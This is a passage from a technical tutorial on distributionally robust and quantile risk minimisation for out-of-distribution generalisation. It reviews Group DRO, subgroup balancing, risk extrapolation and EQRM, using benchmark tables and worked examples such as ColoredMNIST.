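The bound is useful when some neuron fits every group well, but of little use when $\mathrm{OPT}$ is large. Cao and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in this setting, even with a single group. A constant-factor guarantee is therefore about the best one can expect, but this one applies to a single neuron, not to a network with millions of them.

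### Networks that fit every training example

Group DRO has almost no effect once a network has nearly zero loss on every training example. Step 3 multiplies each weight by almost exactly 1, and step 5 has almost no gradient to scale. The network may still do badly on *new* examples from a rare group, but the algorithm uses only the training losses.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The groups combine hair colour with gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so the groups combine the answer with whether such a word is present. The smallest group has 1,521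 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained ResNet-50 models for images and BERT for text, both standard choices around 2020.

They then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by raising the penalty on large parameters (10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA) or by stopping training early. Early stopping meant one pass through the images, instead of the normal 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, or three passes through the text instead of 20. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of the test set, with ERM on the pooled data.

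| Dataset and training | ERM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, but Sagawa and colleagues don't address this when they call the two methods similar. Perhaps the group weights affected which solution the network reached before its losses vanished.

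When a network can't fit all its training data, ERM concentrates the errors in the rare group, where they hardly affect the average. With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so Group DRO's high training accuracy carried over to new images. Under early stopping, average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.8 points. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so early stopping was the only remedy there.

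The method still worked fairly well when the groups were imprecise. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% with the correct groups but far above ERM's 37.8%. However, they had made the Waterbirds validation set more balanced than the training set, and they say that with a random split, choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy would have been harder and noisier.

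### An allowance for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, and on the largest by only 1.0. Equal training losses would therefore still mean unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding to each group's training risk $\hat R^e$ an allowance that depends on its number of examples $n_e$:

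$$\min_f \max_e \left\{ \hat R^e(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_e}} \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ is tuned, and 2 worked best for Waterbirds. The allowance is then $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498 images by Idrissi and colleagues' count. The smallest group's training loss must therefore be 0.23 lower than the largest group's for the two to tie. At $C = 4$ the correction was too strong, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse. Under ERM the allowance would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

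The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and test differed less, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%.

### Later comparisons with simple balancing

In all three datasets, the rare group is also the one on which the easy shortcut fails, so a simpler alternative is to balance the groups and leave out the adaptive weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM that samples each group equally often, after tuning both. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on every dataset, with 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI.

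Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider search, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and training each combination five times. They also tested *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, in groups that depend on whether they mention certain identities, such as a religion. The figures are again worst-group accuracies in per cent.

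| Dataset | ERM on pooled data | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Among the three methods that use group labels, the only statistically significant difference was Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. That lead may be so large because groups with equal numbers of examples can still differ in difficulty, and Group DRO can adjust for this by weighting groups according to their losses. On the other three datasets, balancing the groups seems to provide most of the benefit. Training with subsampling was also about seven times faster than with Group DRO.

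Plain ERM did much better than in the earlier experiments, with 79.7% on CelebA compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison. The wider search probably explains a good part of the improvement. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Group DRO lost 14.9 points and subsampling 10.4. Someone who can label only some of the data should probably start with the validation set.

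### A separate head for each domain

A single predictor must compromise when the domains require different decision rules. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, NeurIPS 2025) proposes giving each domain its own *head*, the final layer that turns the network's features into a prediction. All the heads share the earlier layers.

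With $R_{i,j}$ for the risk of head $i$ on domain $j$, the objective is

$$\min \; \sum_i R_{i,i} + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}.$$

The sum trains each head to perform well on its own domain. The maximum penalises the worst of the $m^2$ pairings of head and domain, since the model doesn't know at test time which domain an input belongs to. Training uses the same exponential weight updates, with one weight per pairing. At test time the model either averages the outputs of all the heads or uses a small extra network to set how much each head contributes.

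Over five runs, the new method raised worst-group accuracy above that of Group DRO, from 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.9 points. The gain on Waterbirds is no larger than the spread between runs. Over eight subgroup datasets, mean worst-group accuracy was 67.4% for Group DRO and 69.5% for the new method. Group DRO with several heads but the old objective reached 67.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from the pairings. Simple reweighting of the groups, which needs the least compute of the alternatives, reached 68.7% on the same datasets, less than one point below the new method.

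The benefit is less clear for new domains. On the fifth hospital's slides, the method reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for ERM on a pretrained network. On new iWildCam traps, it scored 31.5 on macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, compared with 31.0 for ERM.

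## Replacing the maximum by a quantile

The largest training risk comes from a single domain, which may be atypical, and the risk on a new domain may be even higher. Eastwood and colleagues replace this maximum with a quantile, the level that the risk on a new domain stays below with a chosen probability. They call the approach quantile risk minimisation (QRM). It follows a long-standing practice in control theory and other fields of replacing worst-case guarantees with less conservative ones that hold with high probability.

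### A risk level that holds with probability α

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution over domains that, by assumption, supplies both the training domains and any future one. For hospitals, a draw could mean picking one at random from all the candidates. QRM looks for a predictor $f$ and a level $t$ that solve

$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(R^e(f) \le t\big) \ge \alpha.$$

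This is the ceiling form of the worst-group objective with one change. The ceiling has to hold with probability α over all possible domains, where previously it had to hold for every training domain. For a given predictor, the lowest such ceiling is the α-quantile of its risk distribution, $Q_f(\alpha)$, so the problem is the same as

$$\min_f \; Q_f(\alpha).$$

The second form is the useful one in practice because nobody can write down a distribution over hospitals, while a risk is a single number and each training domain supplies one draw from the risk distribution. But this form does not distinguish between two domains with equal risks, even if the predictor fails on them for unrelated reasons.

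Eastwood and colleagues prove that at α = 1, QRM minimises the worst-case risk over all the domains that $\mathcal{D}$ can produce, ignoring any set of domains with total probability zero. These domains are a much larger set than the training domains, so α = 1 is not the worst-group objective. At α = 0.5, QRM minimises the median risk. They prove that this matches the average-case problem if the mean and median risk coincide for every predictor that the model can represent. This condition is strong, because a single predictor whose mean and median risk differ violates it, such as the uneven predictor from the five-domain example, with a mean of 0.40 and a median of 0.30.

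### One training step

Empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM) is the algorithm for solving this with real data. Each step goes as follows.

1. Compute the average loss on each training domain.
2. Fit an estimate of the risk distribution to these $m$ numbers.
3. Find the level $\hat q$ at which the estimated cumulative distribution reaches α.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers $\hat q$.

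The level $\hat q$ is a function of the domain risks, so the chain rule turns step 4 into a weighted sum of domain gradients:

$$\nabla \hat q = \sum_e w_e \nabla R^e, \qquad w_e = \frac{\partial \hat q}{\partial R^e}.$$

The weights sum to one because adding a constant to every risk raises the quantile by the same constant. EQRM therefore trains with changing domain weights, as Group DRO does. Group DRO builds up its weights from all the losses so far, while EQRM computes its weights from only the current risks.

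On iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues used batches of 32 images from eight camera traps, or about four images per trap. Averages over four images are very noisy, and this sampling noise adds to the real differences between traps, so small batches make the traps look more different than they are. It is unclear how much this affects the trained predictor.

They also started from a network trained with ERM and often needed a lower learning rate when they switched to EQRM, because its loss and gradients tend to be much larger than those of other methods. By default, their runs on a suite of smaller image datasets used 2,500 steps of ERM, then EQRM with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They had not yet studied these choices systematically.

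### Three estimates of the risk distribution

Step 2 does not specify how to estimate a distribution from what may be only a few risks. The empirical distribution gives each observed risk probability $1/m$. Its quantile is always one of the observed risks, so only one domain's gradient contributes to each update, and that domain can change abruptly when the order of the risks changes.

The second option is to fit a normal distribution. With $\hat\mu$ for the mean of the $m$ risks, $\hat\sigma$ for their sample standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, the objective becomes

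$$\hat q = \hat\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma.$$

At α = 0.5 the second term vanishes and this is ERM. At α = 0.9 it adds 1.28 standard deviations.

The third option, kernel smoothing, replaces each observed risk by a small normal distribution centred on it and averages them:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - R^e}{h}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the bandwidth $h$ is the standard deviation of each small distribution. There is no formula for the quantile, so EQRM finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The default bandwidth is the "Gaussian-optimal" rule,

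$$h = \left(\frac{4}{3m}\right)^{0.2} \hat\sigma.$$

The main alternative is Silverman's rule,

$$h = m^{-0.2}\,\min\left(\hat\sigma,\; \frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.34}\right),$$

where IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles of the risks. For normally distributed risks, IQR/1.34 is close to the standard deviation, so the two rules nearly agree. They differ when a few risks lie far from the rest.

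In the five-domain example, with risks of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.285 and the interquartile range is 0.10. The default bandwidth is 0.219 and Silverman's is 0.054. The table shows the estimated quantiles.

| α | Raw | Gaussian | Kernel, default bandwidth | Kernel, Silverman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
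| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 0.99 |

The flat predictor has a quantile of 0.45 under every estimate because its risk is the same in every domain. At α = 0.8, minimising the raw estimate therefore selects the uneven predictor, while minimising any of the other three selects the flat one. With so few domains, the choice of estimator can matter as much as the choice of α.

Eastwood and colleagues found that Silverman's rule worked very well, the Gaussian-optimal rule worked well, and a rule that uses the median distance between pairs of risks did poorly. They still kept the Gaussian-optimal rule as the default because of how it behaves when α is close to 1.

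### Above the largest training risk

The raw distribution gives zero probability to any risk above 0.90, which is too optimistic because it rules out a new domain worse than the worst training domain. For a predictor chosen before drawing five training domains and one new one, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest risk (ignoring ties), so the new domain is the worst with probability 1/6, or about 17%. For a predictor trained on the five, the probability is presumably higher. The Gaussian estimate puts 4% of the probability above 0.90 and the default kernel estimate puts 10%, so neither seems too high here.

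This upper tail changes what happens as α approaches 1. The raw quantile can't rise above the largest training risk, but the smoothed quantiles grow without limit unless the risks are all equal. For the Gaussian estimate, the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that some predictor has the same risk $r_0$ on every training domain. Its estimated quantile is $r_0$ for every α. The EQRM solution does at least as well, so

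$$\hat\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma \le r_0.$$

If losses can't be negative, then $\hat\sigma \le r_0/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. As α approaches 1, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ goes to infinity, so the spread must go to zero. The mean also stays at or below $r_0$. In the limit, EQRM therefore finds an *invariant-risk predictor*, one with the same risk in every domain, and its risk is the lowest that any such predictor can achieve.

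The kernel version has the same limit if a bandwidth near zero implies a spread near zero. The default rule guarantees this because it sets the bandwidth to a multiple of $\hat\sigma$. Under Silverman's rule, the bandwidth can be zero even when the risks differ. For example, if the risk is 0.30 on four domains and 0.90 on the fifth, the interquartile range is zero, so the bandwidth is zero and the estimate reverts to the raw distribution.

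The bound on the standard deviation approaches its limit slowly as α approaches 1. For $r_0 = 0.45$, it is 0.19 at α = 0.99 and still 0.09 at α = 0.999999. In an experiment with coloured digits, Eastwood and colleagues used $\alpha = 1 - e^{-1000}$, which adds about 45 standard deviations to the mean. At that value, α is no longer believable as a probability and serves only as a penalty weight.

Equal risks can also all be high. Suppose one predictor has risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 on the five training domains, and a flat predictor has a risk of 0.45 on each. Above α ≈ 0.9998, the Gaussian objective selects the flat predictor. Minimising the maximum would never do so, because 0.45 is higher than all five of the first predictor's risks. Selecting the flat predictor makes sense only if the modest differences between the training domains indicate that much larger differences will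 appear in new domains.

### Risk extrapolation

Someone might well believe that. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that new domains differ in the same ways as the training domains but perhaps by more. The worst-group objective covers every mixture of the training domains, with weights of at least zero. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

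$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1\\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_e \lambda_e R^e = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e.$$

A limit of zero gives the worst-group objective. With five domains and a limit of −0.1, the worst domain has weight 1.4 and each of the others has −0.1, so the uneven predictor scores 1.15 instead of 0.90.

A negative weight extends a difference between two domains beyond the data. Suppose that 10% of the scans from one hospital and 30% of those from another come from a portable machine. Weighting the hospitals by −0.5 and 1.5 describes one where the share is 40%. Weights of −4 and 5 would give a share of 110%, which is impossible. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolated "distribution" need not be a valid probability distribution.

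They also propose a simpler version, V-REx, which adds a multiple β of the variance of the risks to their sum. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) notes that they found this version smoother to optimise. It is a close relative of Gaussian EQRM, which penalises the standard deviation. For a given predictor, Eastwood and colleagues show that the two penalties match when

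$$\beta = \frac{m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\hat\sigma}.$$

For the uneven predictor at α = 0.9, β is about 22. If the spread of its risks were ten times smaller, β would have to be about 225 for the same α. As the risks come together, the pressure to equalise them fades if β is held constant, but not if α is.

Gaussian EQRM has negative weights too. On the five domains at α = 0.9, the weights $w_e$ are −0.02, 0.03, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.76. The easiest domain has the negative weight, so a training step pushes slightly towards a higher loss on it. Krueger and colleagues argue that raising the lowest risks can be necessary for good performance elsewhere, because it may be the only way to stop the model using a feature whose meaning changes.

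They also warn that the method can't distinguish a domain that the model has not learned from one whose labels are noisy, so the model may end up making equally bad predictions everywhere. In a toy case, one domain has risk $\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the model's only parameter, and the other consists of noise and has risk 4 whatever $\theta$ is. The sensible choice is $\theta = 0$. But for any α above about 0.76, the Gaussian objective has a local maximum there and its minimum at $\theta = \pm 2$, where the first domain's risk has risen from 0 to 4 and the second's is unchanged.

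### When equal risks identify the causes

The case for equal risks is strongest when domains differ in many ways but the label always depends on its causes in the same way. A predictor that uses only the causes then does equally well in every domain. Eastwood and colleagues prove a partial converse, that equal risks are enough to find this predictor under the following assumptions.

- The label is $Y = \beta^\top X + N$, where $X$ contains the observed features, $N$ is noise and $\beta$ is nonzero only for the causes of $Y$.
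- The model is linear and the loss is squared error.
- The causal predictor, with coefficients $\beta$, has the same risk in every domain.
- No other linear predictor has equal risks that are as low or lower.

The fourth assumption paraphrases a condition on the features. If a predictor's coefficients differ from $\beta$ by $x$, its risk on domain $e$ exceeds the causal predictor's by

$$x^\top \mathrm{Cov}_e(X,X)\,x + 2\,x^\top \mathrm{Cov}_e(X,N),$$

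for features with mean zero. The condition is that $x = 0$ is the only solution for which this excess is the same in all domains and not positive. Given the condition, the theorem follows almost at once, so most of the work lies in showing when the condition holds. One sufficient case is a baseline domain plus, for each feature, a domain in which something has fixed that feature at a nonzero value. Features that are not effects of $Y$ need no such intervention, provided they vary enough to separate their influences. By Eastwood and colleagues' account, the corresponding theorem for risk extrapolation needs three distinct interventions on every feature.

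The regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues shows both sides of this. There, $X_1$ causes the label $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. Write $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for the variances of $X_1$, the noise in $Y$ and the noise in $X_2$. A predictor with coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ has the risk

$$(b_1 + b_2 - 1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (b_2 - 1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + b_2^2\,\sigma_2^2.$$

To equalise the risks, the predictor must remove the terms whose variances change.

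| What changes between domains | Lowest equal-risk predictor |
|---|---|
| Noise in $X_2$ | $X_1$ alone (causal) |
| $X_1$ | A blend of $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| Noise in $Y$ | $X_2$ alone |
| $X_1$ and noise in $Y$ | $X_2$ alone |

In the second row, Eastwood and colleagues put all the weight on the less noisy feature, but the formula gives a lower risk for a blend. The weight on $X_2$ should be $\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$. When both noise variances equal 1, the blend has a risk of 0.5, compared with 1 for either feature alone. Equal risks therefore don't identify the cause in that row.

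They tested the first row with 1,000 simulated domains and 200,000 examples in each, keeping $\sigma_Y^2$ at 2 while the noise in $X_2$ varied. For each quantile of the test risks, the predictor trained at the matching α did best. The coefficients approached those of the causal predictor as α approached 1, which follows from the formula. A predictor's risk rises with the noise in $X_2$, so the α-quantile of the risk occurs at the α-quantile of the noise variance, $s_\alpha$, and the best coefficient on $X_2$ is $2/(2+s_\alpha)$. Values of 1, 4 and 18 for $s_\alpha$ give coefficients of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.10. Because the noise has no upper limit, the coefficient approaches zero as α approaches 1.

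The last row, where EQRM fails, is the case Arjovsky and colleagues posed. Using $X_2$ alone gives a risk of exactly 1 in both of their training domains, so EQRM tends towards that predictor as α approaches 1. It is then as vulnerable as the worst-group solution to a new domain that fixes $X_2$ at an extreme value. Invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues propose, looks for the same regression function in every domain instead of the same risk, so label noise that varies between domains doesn't rule out the causal predictor.

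Eastwood and colleagues reply that finding causes and performing reliably are separate goals. If the label noise may grow without limit while $X_2$ stays a faithful measurement of $Y$, the predictor that uses $X_2$ has a constant risk and the causal predictor doesn't. This is a fair point, but someone must then know which of the two mechanisms will hold in new domains.

### The superquantile as the exact link to DRO

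The exact link between QRM and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the superquantile. With $m$ equally weighted domains, the superquantile at level $\alpha$ is the largest risk over the mixtures that give no domain a weight above $1/((1-\alpha)m)$. Eastwood and colleagues point out that minimising it is therefore a DRO problem, with those mixtures as the uncertainty set. When $\alpha$ is at least $1 - 1/m$, the cap is 1 or more, so the set contains all mixtures of the training domains and the problem is exactly the worst-group objective. This threshold for $\alpha$ is 0.8 for five domains and about 0.996 for the 243 training traps of iWildCam.

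The quantile can't be written as a maximum over mixtures, because such a maximum is a convex function of the list of risks and a quantile isn't. Suppose that predictor A has risks of 0, 1 and 0 on three domains and predictor B has 1, 0 and 0. Both have a median of 0. If the risks change linearly between the two predictors, the one halfway has risks of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its median is 0.5. A worse solution therefore lies between two equally good ones, and such a hump can keep gradient descent from reaching a better solution even in linear regression. The superquantile avoids this problem because it is convex in the parameters whenever the domain risks are. Gaussian smoothing does not fully fix the quantile, as the toy case with $\theta$ showed.

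The raw quantile does not depend on how large the risks above it are, though the Gaussian and default kernel estimates partly reflect those risks through the standard deviation. The superquantile averages the risks above the quantile but does not depend on how low the risks below it are. It is never lower than the quantile at the same α, so a low superquantile guarantees a low quantile, though the gap can be large.

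### How many domains the guarantee needs

EQRM's main attraction is that α has a plain meaning, the probability that a new domain's risk stays below the trained level. Eastwood and colleagues support this with a convergence bound. With high probability, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$Q_f(\alpha - \varepsilon_2) \le \hat Q_f(\alpha) + \varepsilon_1,$$

where $\hat Q_f$ is the estimated quantile. The error $\varepsilon_1$ in the risk shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, while the error $\varepsilon_2$ in the probability shrinks only with the number of domains. A million photographs from five traps give excellent estimates of five risks and very little information about the sixth.

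The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in estimating how a predictor's risk is distributed across domains. It applies to a single predictor chosen before seeing the domains, whose risk on each sampled domain is known. At 95% confidence, the estimated probability that the risk falls below any given threshold is off by at most 0.61 with five domains, 0.14 with 100 and 0.09 with 243. Even in this easy case, the 0.9-quantile estimated from 100 domains may really be the 0.76-quantile.

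Training makes matters harder, because the bound must hold for all predictors at once. In Eastwood and colleagues' full theorem, the probability that too few domains spoil the estimate is at most

$$8\,\mathcal{N}\, e^{-m\varepsilon^2/64}$$

for the usual estimators. Here $\varepsilon$ is the part of $\varepsilon_2$ due to sampling, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many clearly different risk distributions the model class can produce. Smoothing keeps $\mathcal{N}$ finite but adds some bias to $\varepsilon_2$. With $\mathcal{N}$ at its minimum of 1, an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 32,500 domains. Real problems surely need fewer than such a bound suggests, but no one should read α = 0.9 as a 90% guarantee after training on a few hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues say as much: with few domains, α still controls how cautious the predictor is, but its exact value means less.

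The domains must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. Hospitals share suppliers and funders, so data that happens to be available rarely meets this condition. Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training a system on their data and deploying it in all US hospitals. This would be expensive, but it would satisfy the assumption far better than most existing datasets do. It would offer no assurance about hospitals abroad or ones that open later.

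Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, object to the assumption itself. Drawing on the statistician Peter Walley's work, they argue that a distribution over possible distributions reduces to a single distribution, which brings back the ordinary assumption that training and future data come from the same source. This is right for a single photograph from a random trap, because drawing a trap and then a photograph from it is the same as drawing from one mixture. But QRM concerns the risk on a whole trap, and the mixture doesn't determine how that risk varies between traps. The objection is stronger when future domains may come from a different source than the training domains, since no value of α then has its intended meaning.

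Singh and colleagues propose training one model for a continuous range of levels, with the superquantile of the domain risks as the measure, and letting the user set the level at deployment. The engineer who builds a diagnostic model, for example, often doesn't know where it will run or how cautious its users want to be, while the doctor who uses it may know both. But the doctor still has to choose a level and needs to understand what that choice does.

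## What α = 0.5 means, and which α reproduces the worst-group objective

In quantile risk minimisation, α = 0.5 stands for the typical domain and α = 1 for the worst case, so α = 1 reproduces the worst-group objective. In an experiment with coloured digits, Eastwood and colleagues remark that α = 0.5 gives the best worst-domain risk over the two training domains, which they call "the preferred solution of DRO". With two training domains, α = 0.5 gives ERM, so the remark doesn't hold in general. It is close to true here only because ERM and the worst-group objective lead to the same decisions on this dataset.

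### Coloured digits

The dataset is ColoredMNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues' paper on invariant risk minimisation. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape correctly predicts its label only 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour correctly predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

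A classifier that classifies by colour is therefore right on 85% of the training images, averaged over the two domains, and on 10% of the test images. One that classifies by shape is right on 75% of the images in every domain. The aim is to learn to classify by shape from training data in which colour predicts the label more accurately.

### The objective with two domains

Write $a$ for the lower of the two training risks and $b$ for the higher. The sample standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by $\sqrt 2$, so the Gaussian version of EQRM minimises

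$$\hat q = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt 2}\,(b-a).$$

At α = 0.5 this objective is ERM, as it is for any number of domains. It equals the maximum, $b$, when $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\sqrt 2 = 1/2$, which gives $\alpha = \Phi(1/\sqrt 2) \approx 0.76$.

Kernel smoothing gives nearly the same picture. The estimate consists of two equally wide bumps, one at $a$ and one at $b$, so exactly half the probability lies below the midpoint, and α = 0.5 is again ERM. The default bandwidth is about $0.652\,(b-a)$. The estimated probability of a risk at or below $b$ is then

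$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(1/0.652) + \Phi(0)\big] \approx \tfrac12(0.937 + 0.5) \approx 0.72,$$

so the objective equals the maximum at α ≈ 0.72.

With the raw estimate, by contrast, the 0.5-quantile is $a$, because each risk has probability 1/2 and $a$ is the smallest level that covers at least half the domains. Minimising this quantile means fitting whichever domain is easier and ignoring the other. Any α above 0.5 gives $b$.

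In every case the objective is a weighted sum of the two risks, with weights that depend only on α. The table lists the weight on the worse domain first, then the weight on the better one.

| α | Raw | Gaussian | Kernel, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 1 and 0 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.76 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.11 and −0.11 |
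| 0.90 | 1 and 0 | 1.41 and −0.41 | 1.57 and −0.57 |
| 0.99 | 1 and 0 | 2.14 and −1.14 | 2.34 and −1.34 |

When α is above 0.76, or 0.72 with the kernel, the better domain has a negative weight. The objective then goes beyond the worst case over mixtures of the two domains and penalises the gap between their risks. It is the same as the first version of risk extrapolation by Krueger and colleagues, with the limit $\lambda_{\min}$ set to the weight on the better domain.

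So the remark can't be an exact equivalence. A counterexample is the two-client problem from Mohri and colleagues, where one client's labels are all the same and the other's are coin flips. Smoothed EQRM at α = 0.5 leaves the coin-flip client with a risk of 0.84, while the worst-group objective lowers it to 0.69.

The remark would be exactly true of the superquantile, which for two domains equals the larger of the two risks when α ≥ 0.5. We can't tell whether Eastwood and colleagues had the superquantile in mind.

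### The ideal predictors for the coloured digits

To see why α = 0.5 looks so good on this dataset, we can work out the best predictor for each α given unlimited data. We assume that the colour depends on the shape only through the label, as in the usual construction of the dataset.

ERM pools the two domains, and in the pooled data the colour matches the label 85% of the time. When colour and shape agree, the label they indicate has a probability of 0.94. When they disagree, the odds that the colour is right are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, so the label the colour indicates has a probability of 0.65.

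The worst-group solution is the best predictor for the 80% domain alone, because that domain has the higher risk even under this predictor. The two probabilities become 0.92 and 0.57, which are less confident but still above one half.

Both predictors therefore follow the colour whenever the two signals disagree, so they make the same decision on every image. Their accuracy is 90% and 80% in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. Measured by accuracy, α = 0.5 ties with the worst-group objective for the best possible result on the worse training domain. The figure accompanying the remark shows accuracies, which may be why the two objectives looked the same.

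They differ slightly in cross-entropy. The next table gives the risks of the ideal predictor for several values of α, using the Gaussian estimate.

| α | Risk, 90% domain | Risk, 80% domain | Risk, test domain | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ERM) | 0.286 | 0.423 | 1.381 | 10 |
| 0.76 (worst-group) | 0.308 | 0.415 | 1.169 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 1.038 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.382 | 0.441 | 0.855 | 75 |
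| 0.9999996 or above (shape only) | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75 |

The lowest worst-domain risk is 0.415, at α = 0.76. ERM's is 0.423, and even α = 0.90 does slightly better than ERM. Differences this small would be hard to notice in a plot of trained networks. With the raw estimate, α = 0.5 would give the highest risk on the harder domain of any choice in the table, because it would fit the 90% domain alone. Its risks would be 0.277 on the 90% domain and 0.454 on the harder one.

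A domain's distribution changes linearly with the rate at which colour matches the label, so a weighted sum of the two risks is the risk on a third domain with its own match rate. If the 80% domain has weight $w$ and the 90% domain has weight $1-w$, that rate is $0.9 - 0.1w$. At α = 0.5 the weight is 0.5 and the rate is 85%. At α = 0.99 the weight is 2.14 and the rate is about 69%, so EQRM with a high α trains for an unobserved domain whose match rate is lower than that of either training domain.

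At α ≈ 0.92 the match rate falls below 75%. Shape is then more reliable than colour, so the ideal decisions switch to shape. At a weight of 4 the match rate is 50%, so colour carries no information and the best predictor ignores it. Both training risks are then equal, and raising α further changes nothing.

The weights in the worst-group objective can't be negative, so it covers only mixtures of the training domains, with match rates between 80% and 90%. Colour is the better predictor in all of these mixtures. The test domain's match rate is 10%, far outside that range, so Group DRO can minimise its objective exactly and still fail on the test domain.

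### What the trained networks did

Eastwood and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 390 units each, by several methods. They started each method from either random parameters or a network first trained with ERM for 400 steps. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Method | Random start | Start from ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 | 27.9 |
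| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| V-REx | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| EQRM | 53.4 | 71.4 |

ERM on grey digits, where there is no colour to learn, reached 72.1%. V-REx and EQRM came close to that after pretraining, and the difference between them was smaller than the spread between seeds. The difference between ERM and Group DRO was also smaller than the spread between seeds, as expected if their ideal decisions are identical.

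Both did better than the ideal colour-follower's 10%. Perhaps this is because a trained network's probabilities vary from image to image, so on some images where the signals disagree, it gives the label indicated by colour a probability below one half.

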